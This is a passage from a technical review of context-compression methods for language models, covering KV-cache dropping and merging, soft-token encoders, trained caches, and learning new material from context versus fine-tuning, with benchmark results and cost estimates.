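The tests provide the least evidence about how models handle contradictions. One of Chroma's misleading sentences describes advice that the writer used to think was the best, "but not anymore", which resembles an outdated policy in a company's files. Some of the chat-history questions are about facts that change during the conversation, and without reasoning, models generally did better on these than on questions about timing or about several conversations. But a chat history has only one user, whose latest statement is normally the valid one, whereas two authors in a shared corpus may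 disagree, and the later one may be wrong.

The *Critical Role* transcripts most resemble a real archive, since the players digress, repeat themselves and revise earlier events. They are usable as a test only because fans spent years counting what happened in them, which produced an answer key. A company would need a similar key to measure how well a model reads the company's files, and people would have to read the files to compile it.

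## Experiments in compressing documents for repeated use

A company that consults the same manual thousands of times could compress it once and answer every question from the short version. But it would have to compress the manual before anyone has asked a question, and the proofs above show that this is a serious handicap.

*End-to-End Context Compression at Scale* (Li, McLeish and colleagues, 2026) shows that compressing a document before the question is known can sharply reduce accuracy. The paper tests SnapKV, which keeps the cache entries that receive the most attention from the last tokens of the input. With the full cache, Qwen3-4B answered 76.75% of multiple-choice questions about patient records correctly. At a compression ratio of 16, it scored 76.25% when SnapKV had seen the question before choosing which entries to keep, but only 10.5% when SnapKV had not, which is below the 20%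 expected from random guessing among the five options.

### How much reuse it takes to pay off

Let C be the cost of compressing a document, f the cost of answering one question from the full cache, and s the cost of answering it from the short version. Compression pays off after

n = C / (f − s)

questions, and never does if answering from the short version is no cheaper.

Hazy Research reports that training one of its caches, called Cartridges, for a Llama model with 8 billion weights takes about 30 minutes on eight H100s, or 14,400 seconds of GPU time. For users with 128,000 tokens each, trained caches raise the output of one H100 from the 130 tokens a second mentioned above to about 3,400, a factor of 26.4. An answer of 500 tokens then takes 0.15 seconds of GPU time with the trained cache, compared with 3.85 seconds with the full one. The trained cache saves 3.7 seconds per answer, so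 it makes up for its training time after about 3,900 questions. If the answers run to 5,000 tokens, including the model's reasoning, 390 questions are enough.

The calculation assumes that the provider keeps the full cache between questions. If the provider has to repeat the prefill every time, the trained cache breaks even sooner. It also assumes that simultaneous users ask about different documents. When many users share one full cache, a trained cache saves less.

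Compressing a short document may not save any time. *The Optimization Landscape of Learning Compacted Context Models* (Villeneuve, Sandomirsky and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on medical transcripts of 8,192 tokens. Qwen3-4B took 8.44 seconds to answer a question from the full text and 9.65 seconds with a trained cache that had taken 947 seconds to make, so reusing the cache would never recover the time spent making it. With no document, the model took 10.13 seconds. Answer time apparently depended mainly on how much the model wrote.

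### Dropping and merging cache entries

The simplest methods compute the full KV cache and then delete part of it. H2O, for example, keeps the most recent entries and those that have received the most attention so far. KVzip chooses the entries by having the model repeat the document:

1. The model prefills the document as usual.
2. It then reproduces the text, one chunk of about 2,000 tokens at a time.
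3. For each cache entry, the software records the largest share of attention that the entry receives during this repetition.
4. The software drops the entries with the lowest values.

The idea is that a cache entry the model doesn't need to reproduce the text is unlikely to matter for a question about it. This works well at low compression ratios. On RULER inputs of 16,000 tokens, Li and colleagues measured a score of 93.9 at a ratio of 4, slightly above the 93.5 of the full cache. The score fell to 88.7 at a ratio of 8 and 58.0 at 16. Scores drop faster on texts in which nearly every word matters. On GSM8K, a set of short math problems, the score fell from 89% at a ratio of 4 to 62% at 8 and zero at 16.

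KVzip also saves less memory in practice than these ratios suggest. It drops a different number of entries in each attention head, but the usual serving software requires every head to have the same number. According to Li and colleagues, most implementations therefore hide the dropped entries from the model but leave them in memory. The repetition makes the prefill two to three times as long.

Merging combines entries, so that a dropped token can still leave a trace. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *SD-Cache*, train a small network to do this next to a language model whose weights stay fixed. The memory has a set number of slots, M, in each attention head:

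1. The keys and values of the first M tokens fill the slots.
2. For every later token, the network tries to reconstruct the token's key from the keys in the slots. It gives the token a higher novelty score when the reconstruction is poor.
3. Each slot forms a weighted average of the new keys, in which novel tokens count for more, and an average of the new values with the same weights.
4. The slot's content changes to (1 − g) × old content + g × average, where the network chooses g between zero and one.
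5. A matrix that follows the delta rule, as in linear attention, supplies a final correction. The software then discards the matrix.

Once this network has been trained, it can compress a new document in one pass. With five retrieved documents per question, Mistral-7B answered correctly 68.67% of the time at a compression ratio of 16, about three percentage points less than without compression. However, the test is lenient, because a model may already know some of the answers to questions from collections such as TriviaQA. An answer also counts as correct if the expected words occur anywhere in it.

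Villeneuve and colleagues built a simpler merging network, Fast Diamond. They started with an elaborate design and found that removing parts of it raised accuracy from 64.5% to 82.5% in a test with repeated compression. The remaining design uses one attention operation per layer and writes a short cache in 0.05 seconds. At a compression ratio of 8, it reached 92.5% accuracy on the medical transcripts, compared with 98.3% for the full text. The team had trained Fast Diamond on the same kind of multiple-choice questions about other types of documents, which probably gave it an advantage over methods without such training.

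### Turning text into soft tokens

A merging network needs the full cache first, so the document still has to fit into the model's window. An encoder avoids this by shortening the text before the main model reads it. In June 2026, Li and colleagues released Latent Context Language Models (LCLMs), which pair an encoder of 0.6 billion weights with a main model of 4 billion:

1. The software cuts the text into windows of 1,024 tokens.
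2. The encoder reads each window separately and produces one vector per token.
3. The software averages the vectors of every 4, 8 or 16 neighboring tokens, depending on the compression ratio.
4. A small network converts each average into a vector of the size that the main model expects.
5. The main model reads these soft tokens in place of the text, followed by the question in ordinary tokens.

Many earlier soft-token methods left the main model unchanged or trained only a few extra weights. Li and colleagues found that this worked much worse than training all the parts together. They first trained the connecting network alone, then the encoder as well, and finally the main model too, on nearly 400 billion tokens in total. Compressed and ordinary passages alternated in the training text, and the model had to predict the ordinary ones. In a separate task, it had to write out a compressed passage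 word for word.

At a compression ratio of 16, the LCLM was ready to answer 0.21 seconds after receiving 64,000 tokens on one H200 GPU. Qwen3-0.6B, a smaller model that read the full text, took 0.97 seconds and answered 33% of the questions about patient records correctly, compared with 66% for the LCLM. The LCLM also processed a million tokens in 37 GB of memory, while all the cache-dropping methods in the comparison ran out of memory at half that length.

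At a compression ratio of 16, the LCLM's score on RULER fell from 77 with 4,000 tokens to 72 with 8,000 and 67 with 16,000, while the uncompressed model stayed between 93 and 95. If the decline continued, the score would be very low at a million tokens. At a ratio of 4, the score was 91 even with 16,000 tokens. A main model with 8 billion weights predicted text better than one with 4 billion but scored lower on RULER, possibly because the team had chosen the training data to suit the smaller model.

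Li and colleagues also gave the LCLM a tool that returns the original text of any 1,024-token segment. This substantially raised its scores on RULER's retrieval tasks, which supports the idea of reading a compressed corpus first and looking up details afterwards. But a 16,000-token text has only 16 segments and the model was allowed 32 lookups, so it could have reread the whole text. The scores alone therefore don't show that it chose the right segments.

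A model can also take in text as an image. DeepSeek-OCR encodes the image of a page into fewer vectors than the page has text tokens, and a language model decodes the text from these vectors. This is a soft-token compressor with a vision encoder. LCLMs are trained in stages, in the same order that developers use for models that read images.

### Training a cache for one document

An encoder uses the same small amount of computation on every text, while methods that train a cache use far more on each document to try to preserve more of it. Hazy Research first adjusted a short cache until the model could predict the document's own text from it. The model memorized the text almost perfectly with 107 times less memory, but it could not answer other questions about it. Soft tokens optimized for reciting a text had the same weakness.

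Hazy Research therefore has the model make up its own exercises:

1. The software takes a chunk of 512 to 4,096 tokens from the document.
2. A general instruction asks the model to write a message about the chunk, such as a question or a request for a summary.
3. The same model answers the message with the chunk in its context.
4. The model then predicts the same conversation with the short cache in place of the chunk, and gradient descent adjusts the cache to bring the two sets of predictions closer together.

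The training minimizes

Σ_i KL( p(· | chunk, x_<i) ‖ p(· | cache, x_<i) ),

where x_<i is the conversation up to token i and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second probability distribution is from the first. The model's weights never change. The number of exercises can be enormous. For a collection of research papers with 103,280 tokens, a later study at Apple used 130,872 questions and answers, more than one for every token of the text.

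With a Llama model of 3 billion weights, trained caches matched the full text on patient records with up to 10 times less memory and on research papers with up to 100 times less. The second figure is based on the probability the model assigned to the reference answers, which is weaker evidence than correct answers. Hazy Research also trained a cache for a textbook of 484,000 tokens, which shows that the method can handle texts longer than the model's window of 128,000. However, each training exercise draws on a single chunk, so the training never directly rewards connections between distant passages.

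Attention Matching, from *Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching* (2026), avoids most of the training. It keeps a selection of the original keys and calculates new values for them, along with a number b_j that the model adds to the attention score of entry j. For a set of sample queries, the short cache should reproduce two things: the result of attention over the document, and the sum

Z(q) = Σ_i exp(q · k_i / √d),

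which determines how much weight the document gets relative to the question. If one entry replaces 50 similar ones, for example, b_j = ln 50 ≈ 3.9 gives it their combined weight. Finding the values is a least-squares problem, which the software can solve directly. In one of the paper's tests, Qwen3-4B scored 0.444 with the full cache and 0.104 without the document. With 1% of the cache, it scored 0.338 using Attention Matching and 0.127 using KVzip. With 20% of the cache, the two methods were practically equal.

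The calculation can become unstable on longer inputs. At a compression ratio of 16, Li and colleagues found that Attention Matching scored about 70 on RULER with 8,000 tokens but 42 with 16,000. At 512,000 tokens the calculation failed. The Apple team had to divide long documents into four parts and solve each one separately.

*Latent Compaction with Test-Time Training* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) combines these ideas. Its method fills three quarters of the short cache with the original entries that rank highest by a KVzip-like score. The last quarter starts as a mix of entries that receive a lot of attention and entries as different as possible from those. The full model then responds to 480 general prompts about the document. In the first stage of training, gradient descent adjusts the last quarter until attention gives the same results as with the full cache. The second stage adjusts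 all the entries until the model's predictions match those made with the full cache.

With Qwen3-1.7B and a compression ratio of 32, this method scored 96.7% on RULER, while an improved version of KVzip scored 40.0%. The ratio is measured in cache entries. Because the team stores each number in the cache at 32 bits instead of the usual 16, the ratio in bytes is only 16 compared with an ordinary cache.

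When the method compressed telephone directories at a ratio of 16, the model found 88% of the numbers in a directory of 4,000 tokens and 70.5% in one of 16,000. At a ratio of 64, it found almost none, although the cache probably had enough room. A directory of 16,000 tokens contains at most about 280,000 bits, and the 256 cache positions left at that ratio would hold four times as much if each stored as many bits as the single soft token in the experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

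Finding the right cache seems to be the harder part. Without the first stage of training, average accuracy at a compression ratio of 16 fell from 81% to 14%. Villeneuve and colleagues studied this difficulty in a case without compression, where the ideal solution is to leave the cache unchanged, and gradient descent still got stuck. When they plotted the error, the best solution lay in a narrow, steep valley surrounded by a wide plateau where small adjustments barely change the error.

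### The results side by side

Rows from the same test use the same documents and questions, so their scores are comparable. An asterisk marks results that are not comparable with any other row. Scores are percentages, or points out of 100 on RULER. The times in the first five rows apparently exclude the ordinary prefill.

| Test | Method | Model | Tokens per document | Ratio | Full text | Compressed | Effort per document |
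|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical transcripts | Fast Diamond (merging) | Qwen3-4B | 8,192 | 8 | 98.3 | 92.5 | 0.05 s |
| Medical transcripts | LCLM (soft tokens) | Qwen3-4B | 8,192 | 8 | 98.3 | 90.1 | 0.07 s |
| Medical transcripts | Attention Matching | Qwen3-4B | 8,192 | 8 | 98.3 | 83.4 | 56 s |
| Medical transcripts | Cartridges (trained cache) | Qwen3-4B | 8,192 | 8 | 98.3 | 80.6 | 947 s |
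| Medical transcripts | H2O (dropping) | Qwen3-4B | 8,192 | 8 | 98.3 | 74.0 | 0.43 s |
| RULER | LCLM | Qwen3-4B | 16,000 | 4 / 8 / 16 | 93.5 | 90.9 / 85.8 / 67.0 | One pass of a small encoder |
| RULER | KVzip (dropping) | Qwen3-4B | 16,000 | 4 / 8 / 16 | 93.5 | 93.9 / 88.7 / 58.0 | A prefill two to three times as long |
| RULER | Attention Matching | Qwen3-4B | 16,000 | 4 / 8 / 16 | 93.5 | 82.0 / 59.3 / 42.0 | A prefill, then a fit in every layer |
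| General knowledge* | SD-Cache (merging) | Mistral-7B | Five retrieved documents | 16 | about 72 | 68.7 | One pass |
| RULER, other settings* | Latent Compaction (trained cache) | Qwen3-1.7B | 4,000–16,000 | 32 | – | 96.7 | Two stages of 1,000 training steps |
| Patient records* | Cartridges, one per patient | Qwen3-8B | 11,700 | 20 | 87.4 | 78.9 | 80 passes over the exercises |
| Average of several tests* | Cartridges | Llama, 3 and 8 billion weights | 100,000–484,000 | 38.6 | Equal | Equal | 30 minutes on eight H100s |

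Trained caches, which take the most computation, do poorly in the first test, but this may be due to the length of the documents. *Cartridges++* (Laguna, Monteiro and colleagues, 2026), the Apple study, compared them with dropping at two document lengths. On documents of more than 100,000 tokens, trained caches kept much more of the full text's accuracy than dropping did. On articles of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens, simple dropping did as well or better. Training thus seems worthwhile mainly for long texts, which also offer the largest memory savings.

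The Fast Diamond team ran the first test and the LCLM team ran the RULER comparison, so each test may favor its team's own method. LCLMs also did well in the Fast Diamond team's test, where they came second. All the models in the table have 8 billion weights or fewer, so it is unknown how well leading models would work with compressed documents.

### How much depends on the text

*Cartridges at Scale* (Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert, 2026) trained a separate cache for each document in five collections. The next table gives Qwen3-8B's scores with the right document's cache loaded.

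| Collection | No document | Full text | Ratio 2 | Ratio 20 | Ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient records | 37.5 | 87.4 | 81.1 | 78.9 | 77.3 |
| Stories and articles | 43.6 | 82.5 | 78.6 | 77.6 | 76.4 |
| Research papers | 19.2 | 56.7 | 54.9 (ratio 3) | 53.9 | 53.1 |
| Financial reports with tables | 2.9 | 66.8 | 62.7 | 45.0 | 23.0 |
| Technical support notes | 21.1 | 74.7 | 75.8 | 75.0 | 74.7 |

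The 300-person company would need a compression ratio of 100 to fit a year of writing into one window. Compression at that ratio loses no correct answers on the support notes but about two thirds of them on the financial reports. The financial reports average about 1,000 tokens, so a ratio of 100 leaves ten cache positions for a page of figures. An archive with many tables would need a much lower ratio than one made up of instructions.

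Scores on the patient records fall six points at a compression ratio of 2 and only four more between 2 and 100. The training exercises are a more likely cause than lack of room, which should produce most of the loss at high ratios. Hardalov and colleagues found that, for the financial reports, the model had written questions mostly about the prose and too few about the figures in the tables. They now have a larger model write 20 questions at once, with instructions to cover different facts. This also made the exercises up to 20 times cheaper to produce.

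### Combining the caches of many documents

Separate caches are useful for a shared corpus only if a model can read several of them together. Hazy Research reported that a model can do this without further training. The group concatenated the caches of two companies' annual reports and asked questions that required both. The model assigned higher probability to the reference answers than it did with only one cache, or with as much of the two reports as fit in its context window.

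The result was very different with 20 caches. Hardalov and colleagues trained a cache for each of 20 patients, at a compression ratio of 20. The model answered 73.6% of the questions correctly with only the right patient's cache loaded, but 26.0% with all 20 loaded, which was below the 37.5% it reached without any records. Each cache had been trained separately, so the model had never learned to ignore the other 19.

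The remedy is to train the caches together. In a quarter of the training exercises, the software loads other patients' caches alongside the correct one, and the model still has to give the right answer.

| How the caches were trained | Right cache only | All 20 caches |
|---|---|---|
| Separately | 73.6 | 26.0 |
| Together, 10 at a time | 78.9 | 56.4 |
| Together, all 20 at a time | 79.0 | 77.8 |

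Joint training also helped when only the right cache was present. Its results compare well with ordinary text, since the model scored 65.5% when it read the full records of just 10 patients at once. But the middle row shows that caches trained in groups of 10 work much less well in a group of 20. A corpus of thousands of documents would apparently need training with very large groups, which takes a lot of memory. For Qwen3-8B, a group with 500,000 total cache positions takes up about 274 GiB during training, not counting what the training algorithm itself stores.

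One large cache for the whole collection does worse than separate caches. It reached 72.6% on the patient records, although it was larger than the 20 separate caches combined, and at most 14.1% on the financial reports. For collections of several hundred documents, Hardalov and colleagues therefore use a search to choose a few caches for each question. This uses fewer tokens than putting the passages themselves in the context, but the model again has access only to the documents the search selects.

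### Questions about something else

A cache can also make answers worse when the question is unrelated to its document. Laguna and colleagues loaded a cache of patient records into Qwen3-4B and asked when the current Dalai Lama was born. The model chose 1955 from a list that included the correct year, 1935. Its answer included a supposed quotation from the text, "The Dalai Lama was born in 1955", but the records contain no such sentence. When the team asked for a short biography of "John Doe", the model described a man with pancreatic cancer. This answer passed an automatic test of instruction following because it had the right format.

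The full text of an irrelevant document also distracts a model, but less than a trained cache does. Caches with dropped entries distract it about as much as the full text, and Attention Matching falls in between. The cause seems to be that the training exercises all concern the document, so they don't teach the model when to disregard it.

A related failure is more serious for a shared archive. The team asked 50 questions about documents that were not loaded but came from the same field as the loaded one. The model said it lacked the information in 36 to 98% of cases with the full text, no text or dropped entries, but in at most 10% with a trained cache. An employee who asks about a report that nobody has added yet would therefore usually get an invented answer.

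Telling the model to use the document only when it is relevant did not reliably help, but two other measures did. The first mixes general requests into the training, using the answers the model gives without any cache as targets. Making these requests 5% of the training removed much of the harm with little or no loss of accuracy on the document. The second is a filter that compares each new question with the ten most similar training exercises and loads the cache only if they are close enough. It accepted more than 90% of the relevant questions and rejected more than 90% of the irrelevant ones. The relevant questions were about a patient, and the irrelevant ones were exam questions and general instructions. Questions about a different patient would be harder to tell apart from the relevant ones.

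### When a document or the model changes

Compressed caches are tied to one version of a model, as Gou (2026) notes in *From Long Context to Selective Memory*, a survey of compression methods. The methods differ in how much work they require when a document is edited or the model is replaced.

| Method | After an edit to one document | After a change of model |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping entries | Prefill from the edit onward, then score all entries again | Repeat for every document |
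| Merging into slots | Process the document again | Train a new merging network, then process every document |
| Soft tokens | Encode the changed window, then prefill from there | Train a new encoder and main model, then encode every document |
| Attention Matching | Prefill and fit again | Repeat for every document |
| Trained cache | Train that document's cache again | Train every cache again |

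Soft tokens are the easiest to update because the encoder reads each window separately. Correcting a figure changes only one window, but inserting a sentence shifts the boundaries of all later windows unless the software pads the text. Trained caches are harder to update. A single cache for the whole collection has to be retrained after any edit. With one cache per document, only the edited document's cache has to be retrained, but it must still work alongside the others. Hardalov and colleagues trained all the caches of a collection together, so it is still unknown whether a new cache can be added without retraining the old ones.

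A merged memory can take in new text without starting over, which would suit a corpus that keeps growing. But its size is fixed, so each addition degrades what is already stored. When Villeneuve and colleagues compressed a text again after every 1,000 tokens, Fast Diamond was the best method at first, but by 16,000 tokens it had fallen behind a version of H2O that drops entries. Removing a document is harder than adding one, because its content is spread over slots that also hold content from other documents.

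When the model changes, the questions in the training exercises can be reused because they are ordinary text, but the new model has to generate the answers, and each cache has to be trained from scratch. For a model with 8 billion weights, this takes four GPU-hours per 128,000 tokens. At that rate, the company's archive of 100 million tokens would take about 3,100 GPU-hours, and all of arXiv would take 1.4 million, or 40 days on the 1,472 GPUs that trained the astronomy model. That is about seven times as much GPU time per token as that model's first training stage, although the types of GPU may differ. But two H100s could train caches for new papers as they appear in arXiv's computation and language section, which adds about 1.2 million tokens a day.

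An existing encoder is several orders of magnitude faster. It compresses 64,000 tokens in 0.21 seconds, and at that rate one H200 could turn all of arXiv into soft tokens in about 41 hours. At a compression ratio of 16, the result would still be 2.8 billion soft tokens long, enough to fill 2,800 context windows of a million tokens each.

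## Experiments on learning a new subject from context or from training

Most compression experiments test models on questions whose answers are in the document. Someone who has studied a subject can do more, such as translate a sentence that isn't in the textbook or apply a rule to a case it never mentions. To test whether models can do this, researchers use subjects that are unlikely to have appeared in pretraining and supply the material either in the context or as training data.

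### A language learned from one book

Fewer than 200 people speak Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, and it has almost no presence on the web, but a linguist has written a grammar book about it. Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) used this book to build a translation test in *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*. The model receives the several-hundred-page grammar, a bilingual word list and a few hundred translated sentences, and then has to translate new sentences to and from Kalamang.

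The team scored the translations from 0 to 100 with chrF, which compares short sequences of characters in a translation with those in a reference translation. For comparison, one person learned Kalamang from the same materials and took the same test.

| chrF | Kalamang to English | English to Kalamang |
|---|---|---|
| Best model in 2023 | 44.7 | 45.8 |
| Human learner | 51.6 | 57.0 |

Most models of 2023 could not hold the whole book, so the team gave them long excerpts or passages found by a search. A year later, Google put all the material, about 250,000 tokens, into the window of Gemini 1.5 Pro. According to the *Gemini 1.5* report (2024), the model translated from English into Kalamang about as well as the human learner. The person was still better in the other direction. (The textbook that Hazy Research later compressed into a trained cache was a version of the same grammar.)

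The result became a standard example of a model learning a subject from its context, but it did not show what the model had learned from. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) separated the book's translated example sentences from its explanations of the grammar and found that almost all of the improvement came from the examples. Fine-tuning an ordinary translation model worked about as well as giving a language model the book. The grammatical information was more useful for judging whether a sentence is correct and for labeling the parts of words.

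The model had therefore learned to translate mostly from examples, and there is little sign that it used the explanations as a student would. This is still useful learning, since the test sentences were new. It also suggests that, for someone who only wants translations, the book could be compressed by keeping the examples and dropping most of the rest. A linguist with questions about the grammar would still need the explanations.

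### Tests built on unfamiliar material

Kalamang is a single case with a single human learner. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider range, with 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks. Experts invented material such as the legal system of a fictional country, altered existing material, or chose specialized and very recent texts. Preparing one context with its tasks took about 20 hours on average. Without the context, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks, so knowledge from pretraining helps little.

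In one task, the context is the documentation of a fictional drone delivery system. A user asks for an urgent delivery of hazardous material in gusting wind and tells the model to use a nonexistent function to skip the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro met two of the task's four requirements. It correctly refused to use the function, but its alternative plan left out the airspace request that the documentation requires and did not specify which drone should fly where.

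Another model, GPT-5.1, grades the answers against a list of such requirements, 16.6 per task on average. A task counts as solved only if the answer meets every one. *CL-bench Life* applies the same principle to 405 tasks based on everyday material such as group chats, fitness logs and the revision history of a document. The best of ten leading models solved 19.3% of these tasks in April 2026 (*CL-bench Life*, 2026).

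Later scores come from The Aggregate Digest's newsletter, *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), and from two studies, *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) by the AllSpark Team and *Ask Before You Answer* (2026) by Qi, Hu and colleagues.

| Model | Source, 2026 | CL-bench, % solved | CL-bench Life, % solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Dou and colleagues, February | 23.7 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | The Aggregate Digest, May | 27.9 | – |
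| Qwen3.8 | *Learning to Learn from Context*, September | 23.9 | 17.3 |
| Kimi K3 | *Learning to Learn from Context*, September | 27.0 | 20.0 |
| Hy4-preview | *Learning to Learn from Context*, September | 27.6 | 21.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | Qi and colleagues, October | – | 17.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Qi and colleagues, October | – | 12.1 |

None of these comparisons includes Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, so the strongest models may do considerably better. Tencent, which makes Hy4-preview, also helped build CL-bench.

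The contexts in CL-bench average 10,400 tokens, about 1% of a million-token window, so window length cannot explain why models fail three quarters of the tasks. But all the models that Dou and colleagues examined did worse on longer inputs, and Claude Opus 4.5 lost more than 20 percentage points between the shortest and the longest. Skill at retrieval doesn't guarantee success. GPT-5.2 does very well on the retrieval benchmark MRCR but solved 18.1% of the CL-bench tasks, 5.6 percentage points less than its predecessor.

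The ten models did worst on the category of tasks that require working out a law from experimental data or reasoning within a simulated environment, solving 11.8% on average, compared with 17.2% overall. They did much better on legal tasks that require finding and applying an explicit provision than on those that require professional judgment about a complicated case.

### Near misses and unstated requirements

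The low scores partly reflect the strict grading. In *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.1 met 76% of the individual requirements but solved only 22.55% of the tasks. If errors were spread evenly and independently, a model would need to meet about 96% of the requirements to solve even half of the tasks. A grader that wrongly rejected 2% of the requirements in flawless answers would mark more than a quarter of those answers as failures.

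GPT-5.1 missed exactly one requirement in each of 281 tasks. If it had met those requirements too, it would have solved about 37% of all tasks. Three quarters of the missed requirements concerned local rules, such as a prescribed format, the order of steps or how to handle a special case. In one example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asks the model to record anomalies in a stream of events. The context says that the log must contain a certain warning when an event number is missing. The model fails the task if it notices the missing number but omits the warning.

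Only 23% of these local rules could be inferred from the user's request, but 95.5% could be traced to the context. Zhong and colleagues tried twelve methods of retrieving, reorganizing or checking the material, and none improved the share of solved tasks by more than one percentage point. This may be because a search for passages related to the question easily misses a rule about how to write the answer.

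The model could find the rules when told to look for them. In Zhong and colleagues' proposed method, the model first lists everything the context requires of an answer, then writes a draft, checks it against the list and repairs it. The lists covered 94.4% of the local rules in the grading scheme, which the model never saw. Even so, the share of solved tasks rose only to 28.1%. Writing down a rule does not ensure that the model follows it, and some failures have other causes.

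Qi and colleagues found the same weakness in everyday material. In one task, a user pastes in the records of fifty chess games and mentions that they aren't comfortable with chess notation. Two turns later, the user asks which moves would have been better. All four models answered in chess notation. Overall, the models met 81% of the requirements that the request largely spelled out and 67% of the others.

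A fixed set of instructions produced much of the available improvement. It told the model to read every relevant part of the conversation, include every qualifying item and show the figures behind each total. This raised GPT-6 Luna's share of solved tasks from 12.1% to 17.0% and used about 3,000 extra tokens per task. The full method, in which the model writes questions for itself before answering and checks them afterwards, raised the average of the four models from 14.6% to 21.0% and used about five times as many tokens. Models can therefore apply some of the knowledge they seem unable to use, but only when something prompts them to look for it.

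### Training models to use what they read

Developers can also train this ability. The main difficulty is that a model may already know a public document, so it can answer questions about the document without reading it. *Learning to Learn from Context* describes a way around this:

1. A model rewrites each document, changing names and numbers and shuffling the order of lists.
2. It writes questions about the new version, each with a list of requirements for a good answer.
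3. A stronger model answers each question twice, once with the document and once from memory.
4. The software keeps a question only if the answer with the document meets at least 60% of the requirements, the answer from memory meets at most 30%, and the two differ by at least 40 percentage points.
5. The model in training learns from the answers written with the document.

One model answered questions about a well-known technical standard perfectly without seeing it, but scored nearly zero once the names and numbers in the standard were changed. Training on 9,625 examples from 3,515 documents raised the CL-bench score of a Qwen model with 35 billion weights from 13.7% to 22.8%. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for each requirement it met, then raised its score to 24.6%, slightly above that of the far larger Qwen3.8.

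Some of the gain probably comes from practice with this type of test, because the team modeled the subjects and the grading on CL-bench. The model's score on CL-bench Life rose only from 8.4% to 13.8%. But its score on AA-LCR, the test with questions about sets of documents, rose from 62.6 to 69.8. The ability to use a context therefore depends a good deal on training and can improve without a longer window.

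### The same facts in the context and in the weights

The alternative is to train the model on the new material, so that it needs no context. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) exposed a weakness of this approach. The team fine-tuned models on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". The models could complete such sentences, but when asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, they were no more likely to give his name than a random one. The same pattern appeared with real facts. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time.

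The failure seems to occur because training on next-token prediction makes the title more probable after the composer's name, but doesn't make the name more probable after the title. When the sentence is in the context, the model can supply the name from the title, because attention can locate the title and retrieve the name beside it.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared the two routes in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They used made-up words so that pretraining could not help. For example, a model given "femp are more dangerous than glon" should conclude that glon are less dangerous than femp. Other items required it to combine two statements to infer a third. Models that had the statements in their context generally drew such conclusions more reliably than models fine-tuned on the same statements, but fine-tuned models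 could handle some reversals when the facts belonged to a larger body of connected knowledge.

The team then used learning from context, the stronger method, to improve fine-tuning. They had a model with the statements in its context write rephrasings, reversals and further conclusions, and added these to the training data. Fine-tuning on the enlarged data generalized better. The model does the reasoning once, while the text is in its context, and training stores the results.

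Restating whole documents can also make training on them worthwhile. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) further trained Llama 3 8B on 265 books and articles containing 1.3 million tokens, but this did not help it answer questions about them from memory. They therefore had a model write 455 million tokens of new passages about the connections between people, places and ideas in the texts. Training on these passages raised accuracy from 39.5% to 56.2%. This increase was about 80% of the gain the model got from searching the documents while it answered.

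The generated text was 350 times as long as the original. At that ratio, the 1.2 million tokens of papers that arXiv's computation and language section receives each day would become 420 million tokens of training data. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so one H100 doing 400 trillion operations a second, half the peak speed in Meta's tests, could train a model with 8 billion weights on a day's supply in about 14 hours. Generating the text would cost more than the training, about $16,800 a day at Claude Fable 5.2's output price, though a cheaper model might write passages that are good enough.

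### An adapter beside a compressed cache

A company can use both context and weights by giving the model a short cache and a LoRA adapter, the small set of extra weights described above. Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this combination in *Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression*. They trained a separate adapter for each of 20 stories and 20 patient records, using questions and answers the model had written about that document. Then they removed more and more of the document's KV cache and measured how much the adapter helped.

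They scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer in the same order, on a scale from 0 to 100. When much of the cache remained, the adapter improved scores little, and on the stories it sometimes lowered them slightly. With no cache left, it added about 13 points on the stories and 15 to 21 on the patient records. At a compression ratio of 100, which the 300-person company needs, it added roughly half as much.

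The adapter usually worked best when the original model read the document and the adapter was switched on only for the answer. With 0.5% to 1% of the cache left, this raised scores by 7 to 11 points on the stories and 13 to 17 on the patient records. It also lets the provider compute the cache with the original model and switch the adapter on later.

The adapter also takes up memory. For Llama 3.1 8B, the settings in the study imply about 28 million extra weights, or 57 MB at the usual precision. The cache for about 430 tokens takes up the same amount. A story averages 16,000 tokens, so a compression ratio of 100 leaves 160 tokens in the cache. If the version without an adapter could use the adapter's memory for more cache entries, it would keep about 590 tokens, a ratio of 27. The reported gains therefore exaggerate the benefit for someone whose total memory is limited.

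Zuo and colleagues also compared four kinds of training data. The scores are for answers without any of the document in the context.

| What the adapter learned from | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Questions and answers alone | 19–26 |
| Questions and answers with the source passage in view | 11–13 |
| Predicting each passage from the one before | 8–13 |
| The document's text | Close to the model without an adapter |

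The second row uses the same kind of questions as the first, but with the passage in view. The model can copy the answer from the passage, so training does little to make the adapter store anything. The last row agrees with the results for trained caches and continued pretraining, where training to predict a document's words also gave the model little ability to answer questions about it.

### Adding facts without losing old ones

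Training on new material can overwrite what a model learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Separate adapters avoid this because they leave the original weights unchanged, so removing an adapter restores the original model. But a company with thousands of documents would need to choose the right adapters for each question, as it would with separate trained caches.

*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to add knowledge to a single shared model. The model contains a large table of vectors, and each token uses only a few of them. Training on a new text changes only the vectors that this text uses much more than pretraining text does. For the same amount of new knowledge, the model's score on questions about older knowledge fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning, 71% with a LoRA adapter and 11% with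 the selective method.

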